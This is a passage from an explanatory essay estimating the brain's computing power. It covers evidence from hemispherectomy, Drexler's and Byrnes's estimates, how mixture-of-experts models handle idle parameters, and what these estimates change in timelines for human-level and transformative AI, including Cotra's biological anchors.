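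Language can recover well without becoming fully normal. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, summarise a French study of six children who lost the use of the left hemisphere between the ages of four and eight. Their understanding of speech returned to the normal range over the next three to eight years, but they remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen’s encephalitis* describes what appears to be the same group as showing the potential for "complete functional reorganization of language", but it counts any verbal IQ above 70 as normal, and 70 is two standard deviations below the average.

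Some patients do much better than average. *Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports on patients whose surgeons had disconnected one hemisphere. Two of them finished university and have driving licences, while six, or 26 per cent, had severe cognitive impairments. People who lose a hemisphere before birth, a condition called hemihydranencephaly, can also do well. *Hemihydranencephaly* concludes from the published cases that one hemisphere is enough for higher cognitive functions to develop. But doctors may be more likely to publish a case when the patient does surprisingly well. Brain-imaging studies have a similar problem, because patients must lie still and follow instructions. For *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, researchers enrolled 34 people who had had one hemisphere surgically removed or disconnected, and had to exclude nine who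 couldn't complete the scans.

A person with one hemisphere has lost less of the brain than the phrase "half a brain" suggests. In 77 of the 79 operations from which Pulsifer and colleagues drew their patients, surgeons removed the cortex of one side and left the deeper structures. That cortex would normally contain about 9.5 billion neurons, roughly a tenth of the brain's total, though it uses a much larger share of the energy. Even if a university graduate's abilities need only one hemisphere, an estimate of the computing power for those abilities could fall by only a factor of about two.

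### Drexler's comparison of machines and brain regions

Specialisation also allows a different way to estimate the brain's computing power. Drexler starts with a narrow task that a machine already does about as well as a person, and divides the machine's computing power by the fraction of the brain's activity that he thinks the same task would take. This is a version of the functional method that Moravec applied to the retina, and it treats both the brain and the machine as black boxes.

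One of his examples is Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu. It could transcribe spoken English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, and needed about 1e9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. Drexler supposes that the parts of the cortex that deal with hearing and the meaning of words make up at least 1 per cent of the brain, and that transcription would occupy a tenth of them. The task would then take a thousandth of the brain:

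1e9 FLOP/s ÷ 0.001 = 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain

A machine with 1e15 FLOP/s, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, would have 1,000 times that capacity.

The fraction is a guess, and any error in it passes straight through to the answer. If transcription takes a hundredth of the brain, the whole brain comes to only 1e11 FLOP/s. If it takes one ten-thousandth, the answer is 1e13. Drexler makes the same calculation for recognising images at ten frames a second and translating one sentence a second:

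| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed fraction of the brain | Whole-brain FLOP/s | If the fraction is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | 1/1,000 | 1e12 | 1e13 |
| Recognising images | 1e10 | 1/1,000 | 1e13 | 1e14 |
| Translating | 1e11 | 1/100 | 1e13 | 1e14 |

Even with a tenfold error, every figure stays below 1e15. The speech example would reach 1e15 only if transcription took a millionth of the brain's activity, about as much as 100,000 average neurons produce. Drexler considers such fractions implausibly small, especially since they would have to hold for task after task. They aren't obviously impossible, though, given how much a fruit fly does with fewer than 200,000 neurons.

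A more serious difficulty is that the machine and the brain do different jobs. Someone who listens to a sentence also notices who is speaking, where the voice comes from and whether the speaker is annoyed. Drexler tries to allow for this by counting only the activity that transcription would need, but no scan can separate that activity from the rest. If he has attributed too much of the brain to transcription, the whole-brain figure is too low. Carlsmith gives estimates of this type less weight than his own count of synapses and spikes, partly because it is unclear what the visual cortex is doing. He treats the estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is not much too low.

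The choice of tasks may also make the estimate too low. Drexler could use only tasks that machines had mastered by about 2017, and those were probably among the ones that need the least computing power. Abilities still out of reach then, such as planning a research project, might have given a higher figure for the same amount of brain. But the programs he used were not necessarily efficient, and a more efficient program for the same task would lower the estimate.

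Idle neurons affect this method too. Drexler needs the task's share of the brain's activity during the task, but he estimates it from the share of the cortex that the task occupies, and a region at work is usually more active than average. Lennie's figures for the visual cortex suggest that a rich scene might raise spiking to about five times the average or more. If the same were true of speech, a thousandth of the tissue would produce about 0.5 per cent of the activity, and the whole-brain figure would fall from 1e12 to 2e11 FLOP/s. Drexler leaves out this correction and describes the omission as conservative. His method would need only a modest adjustment for idleness, unlike the time-step counts that treat every synapse as busy.

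AI Impacts lists Drexler's result next to estimates of 1e18, 1e22 and 1e25 FLOP/s from Sandberg and Bostrom. Most of the large gap arises because Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain in biological detail, while Drexler asked how much it would take to do the brain's work by any method.

### Leaving out what an AI does not need

Byrnes makes a much smaller allowance for specialisation, although his overall estimate is low. He points out that the human brain uses some of its computation for functions such as smell, which would not help an AI do science. He guesses that leaving out all such functions would save "a factor of 2 or something", not several orders of magnitude.

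The sizes of the brain's parts make this guess reasonable. Drexler puts the visual cortex at a fifth of the brain and the cerebellum at a tenth. Leaving out both would keep 70 per cent of the brain and reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.4. A factor of two would require leaving out half the brain, and a factor of ten would require leaving out 90 per cent. The areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task would almost certainly have to stay.

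Another reason Byrnes leaves out the cerebellum is that he thinks it exists largely to compensate for how slowly neurons pass on signals. Signals travel far faster in a computer, so it might not need a cerebellum even for tasks that depend on one in people. If he is right, the impairments of people born without a cerebellum are a poor guide to what a computer would lose without one. His explanation is controversial, however, and slow signals explain clumsy movements more easily than they explain the delays in language and learning that *Small but Mighty* describes.

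On Drexler's assumptions, a machine that only transcribes speech needs a thousandth of the brain's computing power. The saving would be smaller for a machine that does a scientist's job, because a scientist has to do many different things. If the job required 500 separate circuits, each as large as the one for transcription, they would take up half the brain, and the saving would be the factor of two that Byrnes guesses. If it required only 100, the saving would be tenfold. Nobody has listed the circuits needed for science or any other profession, and doing so would be difficult while so many tasks share the same regions.

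## What unused circuits cost in a computer

A program can skip the arithmetic for an unused circuit, but the computer still has to store the circuit's weights and may have to fetch them quickly when the circuit is needed.

### Running a sparse network on a dense chip

Jacob Cannell made this objection to Byrnes in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Byrnes had concluded that 1e14 FLOP/s, about the speed of one RTX 4090, would be enough to run a human-level AI. Cannell accepted 1e14 synaptic events per second as a median estimate for the brain, but argued that a graphics chip would need about 1e17 FLOP/s to reproduce them.

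His reason is that graphics chips reach their rated speed only on dense arithmetic. To use it, a programmer writes the network's connections as a grid of numbers, with a column for each sending neuron and a row for each receiving one. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so most of the grid is zeros, and the chip multiplies by those too. Cannell reckons that the grid for the cortex would have at least ten entries for every real synapse, and that a simulation would go through it 100 times a second. At one FLOP per entry:

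1e14 synapses × 10 entries per synapse × 100 updates per second = 1e17 FLOP/s

This estimate counts computation at every time step and includes connections that don't exist. Cannell expects the cerebellum to need even more computation because its connections are sparser.

A program could avoid the zeros by fetching only the weights that spikes reach. Cannell argues that the limit would then be memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored numbers. At one byte per weight, 1e14 synaptic events per second require 1e14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 1e12, so the job would take about 100 of them. Chips usually get round this limit by using each number many times per fetch, but a simulation of a single brain uses each weight only once per fetch.

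A low firing rate reduces the bandwidth needed. At Byrnes's preferred rate of 0.1 Hz there would be 1e13 events per second, and ten cards might provide enough bandwidth. Storing all 1e14 weights at one byte each would still take about 4,200 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Memory can require more chips than arithmetic does, even in an estimate that assumes every synapse is busy. The commenter who assumed that each connection operates 1,000 times a second calculated that the arithmetic would need only 17 H100s (a data-centre chip), or about 48 after allowing for inefficiency. Those 48 chips would hold only about 5 per cent of the 68 terabytes of weights, so the commenter raised the number to 960.

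### How much a person stores

Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the brain's layout, because a person's useful knowledge is far less than 1e14 synapses could hold. He guessed that GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion learned numbers, would compress to about 100 gigabytes, and that it holds about 100 times as much as a person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and similar topics. A person's knowledge of these topics would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He guessed that this kind of knowledge occupies a tenth of the cortex, which gives his original estimate of 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate a similar amount.

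The brain may need many synapses for each piece of information. A patch of visual cortex that detects edges in one part of the scene can't use the synapses of another patch, so each has to learn the same job separately. An artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. The visual cortex is only about 18 per cent of the cortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally tidy explanation for the rest. He suggests that a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses, since a synapse both stores a weight and calculates with it.

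Another commenter objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion. Byrnes's method relies on the assumption that a 2022 language model already stores everything needed for human-level language, and how much must be stored is the hardest part of the question.

Byrnes's corrected limit of 100 gigabytes would need five RTX 4090s rather than one. He still thought that one gaming computer would probably be enough, because he had already allowed for errors of this size. In the same update he conceded that he had been careless about the difference between the information a brain stores and its capacity to store more. Learning seems to need a lot of spare capacity, perhaps because the cortex keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case evidence for one of them builds up.

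In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, raised the related possibility that the brain might need all its neurons and synapses to learn, while a much smaller computation could reproduce what it has learned. If so, a machine that had finished learning could do without the spare capacity. But Byrnes expects a human-level AI to keep learning as it works, so it would still need some of that capacity.

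Cannell thinks that the more a program compresses its knowledge, the more operations it needs to use it. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene very compactly, but it has to use all its parameters to reconstruct a single point. A larger, tree-shaped data structure can find the same point in a few steps. On this view, the brain can work with so few operations because it has a huge number of mostly quiet synapses, and a program that compressed the same knowledge into 100 gigabytes would need many more operations.

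Byrnes doubted this because GPT-3, which is compact, did not seem to need more operations than the brain. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3e11 FLOP. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3e12 FLOP in the third of a second that a thought might take, ten times as much as GPT-3. Cannell put the GPT-3 figure at 8e11 FLOP and noted that a brain running at 1e13 FLOP/s would use only 3e11 for the same thought. These figures are too close, and the number of operations in a thought is too uncertain, for the comparison to show whether quiet synapses save operations.

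### How a mixture-of-experts model works

Cannell also said that language models use all their parameters (learned numbers roughly equivalent to synaptic weights) all the time. That was true of GPT-3, but many large, publicly downloadable models now use only a few per cent of their parameters at a time. Engineers can count exactly how many operations and bytes the idle parts of these mixture-of-experts models require.

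A language model handles text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, and represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from other tokens, and the rest processes the token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, this second part consists of many small networks called experts. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing between them:

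1. A small network called the router gives every expert in the layer a score for the current token.
2. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores.
3. Each of these experts produces its own list of numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each list by a weight based on the expert's score, and adds the lists together.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and runs the two with the highest scores, A and C. Their scores add up to 0.9, so A gets a weight of two-thirds and C a weight of one-third, while B and D do no arithmetic. The next layer repeats the process with its own router and experts. Many models also have a shared expert in each layer that runs for every token.

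The numbers are much larger in practice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model that runs 6 of the 384 experts in each layer, plus a shared one. There are about 4 trillion ways to choose those 6. An idle expert therefore adds to the variety of what a layer can do, much as a silent neuron does in a sparse code.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives a full count for a smaller model. It has 23 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 128 experts of about 10 million parameters and a shared expert twice that size. Six of the 128 run for each token:

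Stored: (128 × 9.98 million + 19.96 million) × 23 = 29.8 billion parameters

Run for each token: (6 × 9.98 million + 19.96 million) × 23 = 1.8 billion parameters

Attention and the model's other parts bring the total to 31.7 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token.

An idle expert still takes some computation, because the router has to score it. Scoring usually takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the token's list. This model's lists have 2,688 numbers, while running an expert involves about 10 million parameters, so scoring an expert takes about 1/3,700 of the arithmetic of running it. Skipping an expert therefore takes much less computation than checking idle neurons does in Carlsmith's estimate, where the checks could take as much as the synapses.

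### Counting operations and bytes

In the largest recent models, fewer than one parameter in 15 is active at a time. The figures below come from the developers' reports: *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3*, both from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); the report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash; and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that the South Korean government supports.

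| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
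| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion when writing, 8 billion when reading | 2.9% or 1.4% |

Developers added idle capacity in A.X K2. It has 256 experts in each layer, up from 192 in its predecessor. This increased the total number of parameters, but the number active for each token stayed at 33 billion.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model needs about 2 × 13 billion = 2.6e10 FLOP per token, plus more for attention when the text is long. If all the parameters were active, it would need about 5.7e11 FLOP per token, or about 22 times as much.

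Its memory depends on the total. The model has 43 layers of 256 experts, and each expert has about 25 million parameters, which makes 277 billion. DeepSeek stores these at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. The other 7 billion take about a byte each:

277 billion × 0.5 bytes + 7 billion × 1 byte ≈ 145 gigabytes

An RTX 4090 can, in principle, do arithmetic fast enough to produce about 3,000 tokens per second with this model, but holding the model in memory would take seven of these cards. The parameters used for a single token take up about 10 gigabytes, so a model containing only those would easily fit on one card.

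Idle experts take up memory but use no bandwidth, because the chip reads only the active parameters for each token. An RTX 4090's memory supplies 1,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read 10 gigabytes of active parameters about 100 times. A chip with that speed and bandwidth, generating text for one user, would use only about 3 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, which is the problem Cannell described. If every parameter were active, it would have to read all 145 gigabytes for each token and could manage only about seven tokens per second.

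Real chips perform worse than this arithmetic suggests. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a router causes irregular memory access, which software for dense arithmetic handles poorly. Experts are still much easier to handle than the brain's connections, because each expert is a dense block of millions of parameters that a chip can read all at once. A program that skipped individual synapses would have to fetch single weights from scattered places in memory.

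### Whether idle parameters improve a model

A mixture-of-experts model performs much better than a small model with the same number of active parameters, so its idle parameters do contribute. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares a model that has 36 billion parameters and uses 4 billion per token with a dense model that uses all of its 32 billion. The sparse model scored within a few points of the dense one on every benchmark, with about an eighth as many active parameters. Performance does not depend only on total size, however, since the same sparse model beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion, on a test of software work and a test of banking tasks.

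Finished models are hard to compare because developers train them on different data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training many small models that differ only in design. In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026), total parameters alone accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in performance, and active parameters alone for 64 per cent. A formula combining total parameters with sparsity (how small a share of the experts runs) accounted for 98 per cent. At a given total size, models that ran a larger share of their experts did better. So idle parameters help, but less than active ones.

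When computation is limited, a designer has good reason to add idle experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compared models at five fixed levels of training computation. At every level, sparser models could reach a lower error, and the best of them had more total parameters but fewer active ones. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reported the same pattern.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that models performed worse if they were either too sparse or too dense. In its experiments, with models of up to 9 billion parameters, running about seven experts per token worked best. The disagreement may come partly from what each study held fixed. Idle experts look better when operations are the only limit than when memory is scarce too, because the designer could use the same memory for experts that run more often.

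Extra capacity seems to help most with remembering facts. DeepSeek tested its models before their final stage of training, and these are some of the scores:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 30.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 42.3 | 79.4 |
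| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 55.2 | 76.8 |

The score for facts rises with total size, but the middle model is the best of the three at programming. *DeepSeek-V4* also reports that V4-Flash can match V4-Pro's reasoning, but not its knowledge, if it has more time to think. We would expect this if most facts are dormant at any moment, as Byrnes argues about people. A model can make up for a shortage of operations by working for longer, but the extra time doesn't recover a fact it never stored.

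The table doesn't isolate the effect of idle parameters, because the models differ in other ways. V4-Pro also has the most active parameters, and V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, compared with 32 trillion for V4-Flash. Better training can also outweigh size. DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than twice as many parameters as V4-Flash but scored only 28.3 on the factual questions.

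Idle capacity also has a disadvantage when data is scarce. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared models that each had about 82 million active parameters but between 82 million and 765 million in total, along with some larger models. When trained repeatedly on the same data, mixture-of-experts models overfitted more than dense ones, learning the peculiarities of the examples instead of general patterns. A sparse model that had to learn from as little text as a person reads might therefore gain less from its idle parameters than one trained on plentiful text.

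### How experts differ from brain circuits

An expert seldom matches a skill that a person would recognise, so it is usually not the artificial equivalent of the brain's face region or language network.

Some experts in a mixture-of-experts model could hardly specialise by subject. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token, so the word "bank" goes to the same experts whether the text is about rivers or money. In the other layers the model learns how to route tokens, but developers keep the experts about equally used. During the training of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a correction makes overused experts less likely to run and underused ones more likely. If the work is evenly spread, each expert handles about 1.6 per cent of tokens (6 in 384). An expert in something as rare as calligraphy would therefore have to handle other tokens as well,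 whereas a specialised brain circuit can stay quiet until its task comes up.

Experts can also overlap. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model has only a few large experts, they tend to learn the same common abilities. Newer models use many small experts and a shared one, partly to reduce this duplication. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* points out that a model can predict accurately without a clear division of labour, because changes in one expert can cancel out changes in another that runs at the same time. *EMO* (2026) keeps the architecture of an ordinary model but changes the training objective so that its 128 experts form modules. The need to change the objective suggests that useful modules don't reliably form on their own.

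An expert is also idle for much less time than many brain circuits. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 6 of 256 experts in each layer for every token. If it chose experts uniformly at random, about 99 per cent of those in a layer would have run after 200 tokens, which is less than a page of text. Real text probably uses some experts more than others, so the true share would be lower. Still, most of the model is likely to run within a few seconds, while a person's circuits for chess might be little used for months.

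It is partly a coincidence that the active share of a model's parameters looks similar to the active share of a brain's synapses. At firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz, 1 to 10 per cent of synapses receive a spike in any tenth of a second, and most of the models above use 3 to 5 per cent of their parameters for each token. Over a whole second, the share of synapses would be up to ten times as high, and there is no obvious reason to treat a token as equivalent to a tenth of a second of thought.

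### Sharing idle experts among users

A data centre can keep its experts busy by serving many people at once. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) measured how fast one server with four AMD accelerator cards could write text with that model:

| Users at once | Tokens per second in total | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 89 |
| 32 | 1,042 | 33 |
| 64 | 1,327 | 21 |

With 64 users, the same hardware produced 15 times as much text, though each user received it about a quarter as fast. One user's token needs only 6 of the 256 experts in a layer, or 2.3 per cent. If 64 users' tokens choose their experts independently and evenly, about 78 per cent of the experts are used. Some then process several tokens at once, so the chip can fetch an expert's parameters once and use them for several users. This avoids part of the bandwidth problem that Cannell raised.

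The memory needed per user to store idle experts falls in the same way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 145 gigabytes however many people use it, or about 2.3 gigabytes per user when 64 people share it. Each user also needs some separate memory, because the model stores data about the text it has processed so far. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the part of this data that has to stay in the chip's fast memory takes up 890 bytes per token, or just under a gigabyte for a million tokens.

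A brain serves one person, whose body must supply all the energy and space that its idle circuits take up. A human-level AI in a data centre could have many rarely used circuits and still need little extra hardware per user, as long as its users wanted different things at different times. The same AI in a robot that worked alone would need the whole memory for itself. The same is true of Byrnes's single gaming computer, so his estimate depends heavily on how far a person's knowledge can be compressed.

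### Loading circuits on demand

A machine with one user could keep unused circuits in slower, cheaper memory and load them when needed. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested building an AI from many specialised networks and loading only those that the current task requires. The AI would then pause each time it switched tasks.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already does something like this with part of its knowledge. Besides its 552 billion main parameters, it has 196 billion in look-up tables, which can stay in the server's ordinary memory instead of on the accelerator chips. The model looks up sequences of two to four tokens, and for each token it retrieves about 12,000 of the 196 billion numbers, or roughly 12 kilobytes. The sequences alone determine which entries it needs, so the server can hide most of the delay by starting to fetch them before the layers that use them run.

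Experts are harder to fetch in advance, because a router usually chooses them only when the token reaches the router's layer. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the experts chosen for one token take up about 3.2 gigabytes, not counting the shared ones. Suppose a computer can load 50 gigabytes per second from its ordinary memory and 5 from a solid-state drive. Loading all the chosen experts for every token would take about 0.06 seconds per token from ordinary memory and 0.6 seconds from the drive. The drive would limit the model to fewer than two tokens per second, compared with the 89 a single user got from the AMD server. Keeping recently used experts in fast memory would help, but if most experts run within a few hundred tokens, the computer would have to keep reloading them.

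Loading on demand suits circuits that stay in use for longer. For brain-like circuits, the delay depends on how much storage they need, which is disputed. Suppose an AI divided its knowledge into 10,000 equal modules, like those Zheng and Meister imagined in the prefrontal cortex. If Byrnes's limit of 100 gigabytes is right, each module would take up 10 megabytes and load from the drive in two milliseconds. If the AI needed a byte for each of the brain's 1e14 synapses, each module would take up 10 gigabytes and load in two seconds. A two-second delay would hardly matter for calligraphy, but it would be far too slow for memorising a deck of cards, which involves switching tasks every few tenths of a second.

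## What the dispute changes in forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasters who start from the brain convert an estimate in FLOP/s into a date. Some ask when an affordable computer will reach that speed, and others ask when someone will be able to pay to train a model of that size. If idle neurons have inflated the estimate, both methods give dates that are too late, but usually by a few years rather than decades, because computing power grows exponentially.

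### When affordable hardware matches the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. He had estimated from the retina that this would take 1e14 instructions per second. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of that speed, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He thought nobody would use one to create a single artificial human when there were already plenty of real ones, so he asked when a $1,000 computer would be fast enough.

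If computers double in speed at a steady rate, a tenfold lower estimate of the brain's computing power brings the forecast date for human-level AI forward by log2(10), or about 3.3 doublings. Moravec reported a doubling every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the current growth in computing power available for training leading AI models at 3.6 times a year, which is a doubling every 6.5 months.

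| Growth rate | Doubling time | Estimate 10 times lower | Estimate 100 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Second World War | 24 months | 6.6 years earlier | 13 years earlier |
| 1980s | 18 months | 5 years earlier | 10 years earlier |
| Late 1990s | 12 months | 3.3 years earlier | 6.6 years earlier |
| Leading AI training, 2020s | 6.5 months | 1.8 years earlier | 3.6 years earlier |

The last row combines cheaper hardware with bigger budgets and longer training runs, so the date for a $1,000 computer would move by more than 1.8 years.

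Kurzweil's estimate of 2e16 calculations per second falls by a factor of 200 to 2,000 at realistic firing rates. That is 7.6 to 11 doublings, which would make his date for affordable hardware 8 to 11 years earlier at the late-1990s doubling rate, or 11 to 16 years earlier at the 1980s rate.

Time-step counts can produce even larger errors. AI Impacts lists the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing power to emulate a brain. For a network of spiking neurons at 1e18 FLOP/s, they gave 2042 with ordinary hardware and 2019 with a supercomputer. For a more detailed electrical model at 1e22 FLOP/s, they gave 2068 and 2033. Each tenfold increase in required computing power therefore delays the date by about 6.5 years on ordinary hardware and 3.5 years on a supercomputer. An event count is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than a count with one-millisecond steps.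 If all of the 1e18 FLOP/s came from updating synapses, an event count would move the 2042 date to between 2016 and 2022.

Moravec also raised his own estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls estimating 1e12 operations per second in the 1970s, when the price of transistors was falling a hundredfold every decade. His later figure of 1e14 was a hundred times higher, which amounts to a ten-year delay at that rate.

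The hardware arrived roughly when Moravec expected. By January 2023, consumers could buy an RTX 4090, which comes close to his target, though it cost somewhat more than $1,000. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same unit, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. There was still no human-level AI, because nobody yet had the software for it.

Moravec expected developers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into each machine. AI companies now do much the same, but spend far more than he thought anyone would. Their main cost before they have a working model is training it, so later forecasters estimated that cost directly.

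### From the brain to the cost of training

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), which she defines as AI that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Her estimates are based on "anchors", which are biological quantities such as the brain's computing power.

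Cotra's main calculation starts from Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. She assumes that AI designs are somewhat less efficient than the brain, so a transformative model would need 1e16 FLOP/s to think at human speed. She then estimates how many parameters it would have. In a typical neural network, each parameter takes 1 to 100 FLOP per run, and she expects the network to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, so each parameter would take 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She settles on about 30, which gives 3e14 parameters.

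Larger models need more training examples, and some examples take longer than others. Cotra calls the time that a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did the "effective horizon". It might be a second for predicting the next word, or months for running a research project. Her formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per second of thinking, H is the effective horizon in seconds and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples, with K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8. With 3e14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5e14 examples. If the horizon is 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the result is:

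1e16 × 3.2e4 × 6.5e14 ≈ 2e35 FLOP

Cotra combines probability distributions rather than single values, and her median for horizons in this range is somewhat lower, at about 3e34.

The brain estimate determines both the model's FLOP/s (F) and its number of parameters (P). If the brain needs only 1e14 FLOP/s, F and P each fall tenfold. The smaller P reduces the number of training examples by a factor of 10^0.8, or about 6.3, so training takes about 63 times less computation.

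A correction for idle neurons shouldn't have such a large effect. Cotra partly bases her range for how often the network runs on the brain's firing rate, and she treats parameters as roughly equivalent to synapses. If synapses receive spikes less often than she assumed, a model built on that analogy would still have 3e14 parameters but use each one less often, so its training compute would fall only tenfold. A lower synapse count would also reduce the number of parameters and could justify the full factor of 63. Because Cotra uses a fixed ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter each second, her method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

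She does not rely on this calculation alone. She gives weight to six anchors, which depend on the brain estimate to different extents:

| Anchor | Weight | Median training FLOP | Reduction if the brain estimate is 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 1e27 | 10 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | about 63 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 10 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | about 63 times |
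| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | about 63 times |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | none |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that training would take more computation than the evolution anchor suggests. The genome anchor sets the number of parameters at 7.5e8, the number of bytes in human DNA, so a lower brain estimate reduces only the computation the model does per second. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons appeared, using tiny worms as the typical animal, so it hardly depends on the human brain.

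*Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten article, reports that the forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast assumed that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the computing power needed for training would bring the dates forward by 1.8 years, and a 63-fold cut would bring them forward by 3.2 years.

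Effective computing power grew much faster than Cotra had assumed. The retrospective describes a 2025 review in which John Crox used data from the research group Epoch AI and found that it was growing by a factor of 10.7 a year. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved threefold each year, compared with about 30 per cent in Cotra's model. She had warned that she had studied this part of the model least. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, the expected date moved from 2043 to 2030. With growth of 10.7 times a year, the 63-fold cut would bring the date forward by only 1.7 years, so the error about algorithms mattered far more than a tenfold error about the brain.

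### Learning a skill that seldom comes up

A circuit that runs once in 10,000 steps takes very little computation to use, but training it can take a lot, because it learns only when its task comes up. If it needs a million examples and its task appears once in every 10,000 training steps, training has to last 10 billion steps, and the rest of the network runs throughout. A developer who could make the task appear once in 100 steps would need only 100 million. People do something similar when they practise calligraphy for an hour instead of waiting for occasions to use it.

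If the developer stops training early, the model will probably be worse at the rare skill. Cotra expects models to be better at whatever they have had more opportunity to practise. For example, she expected language models to make fewer mistakes in grammar, which they practise in every sentence, than in keeping a long story consistent.

Rare skills can also account for most of the computing used in training if each example takes a long time. Suppose that 99 per cent of examples last 32 seconds and 1 per cent last a year. The average example then lasts about 3.7 days, roughly 10,000 times as long as it would without the rare skill. This could easily cancel out any reduction in computing from a low firing rate.

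Cotra doesn't think training has to take that much computing power. A model may learn a slow skill partly by learning faster ones, or perform well enough without it. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, had a horizon of about two minutes in games that typically lasted about 20, yet it beat human players. It was excellent at short fights and only decent at long-term strategy.

The computing power needed for training depends heavily on how well skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the examples is at the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder is at the next, ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 per cent, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty is much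 larger than the disagreement about firing rates.

### The computation in a human lifetime

The lifetime anchor avoids horizons and parameters by asking how much computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns. Cotra allows about a billion seconds, or 32 years, for someone to reach their most productive age:

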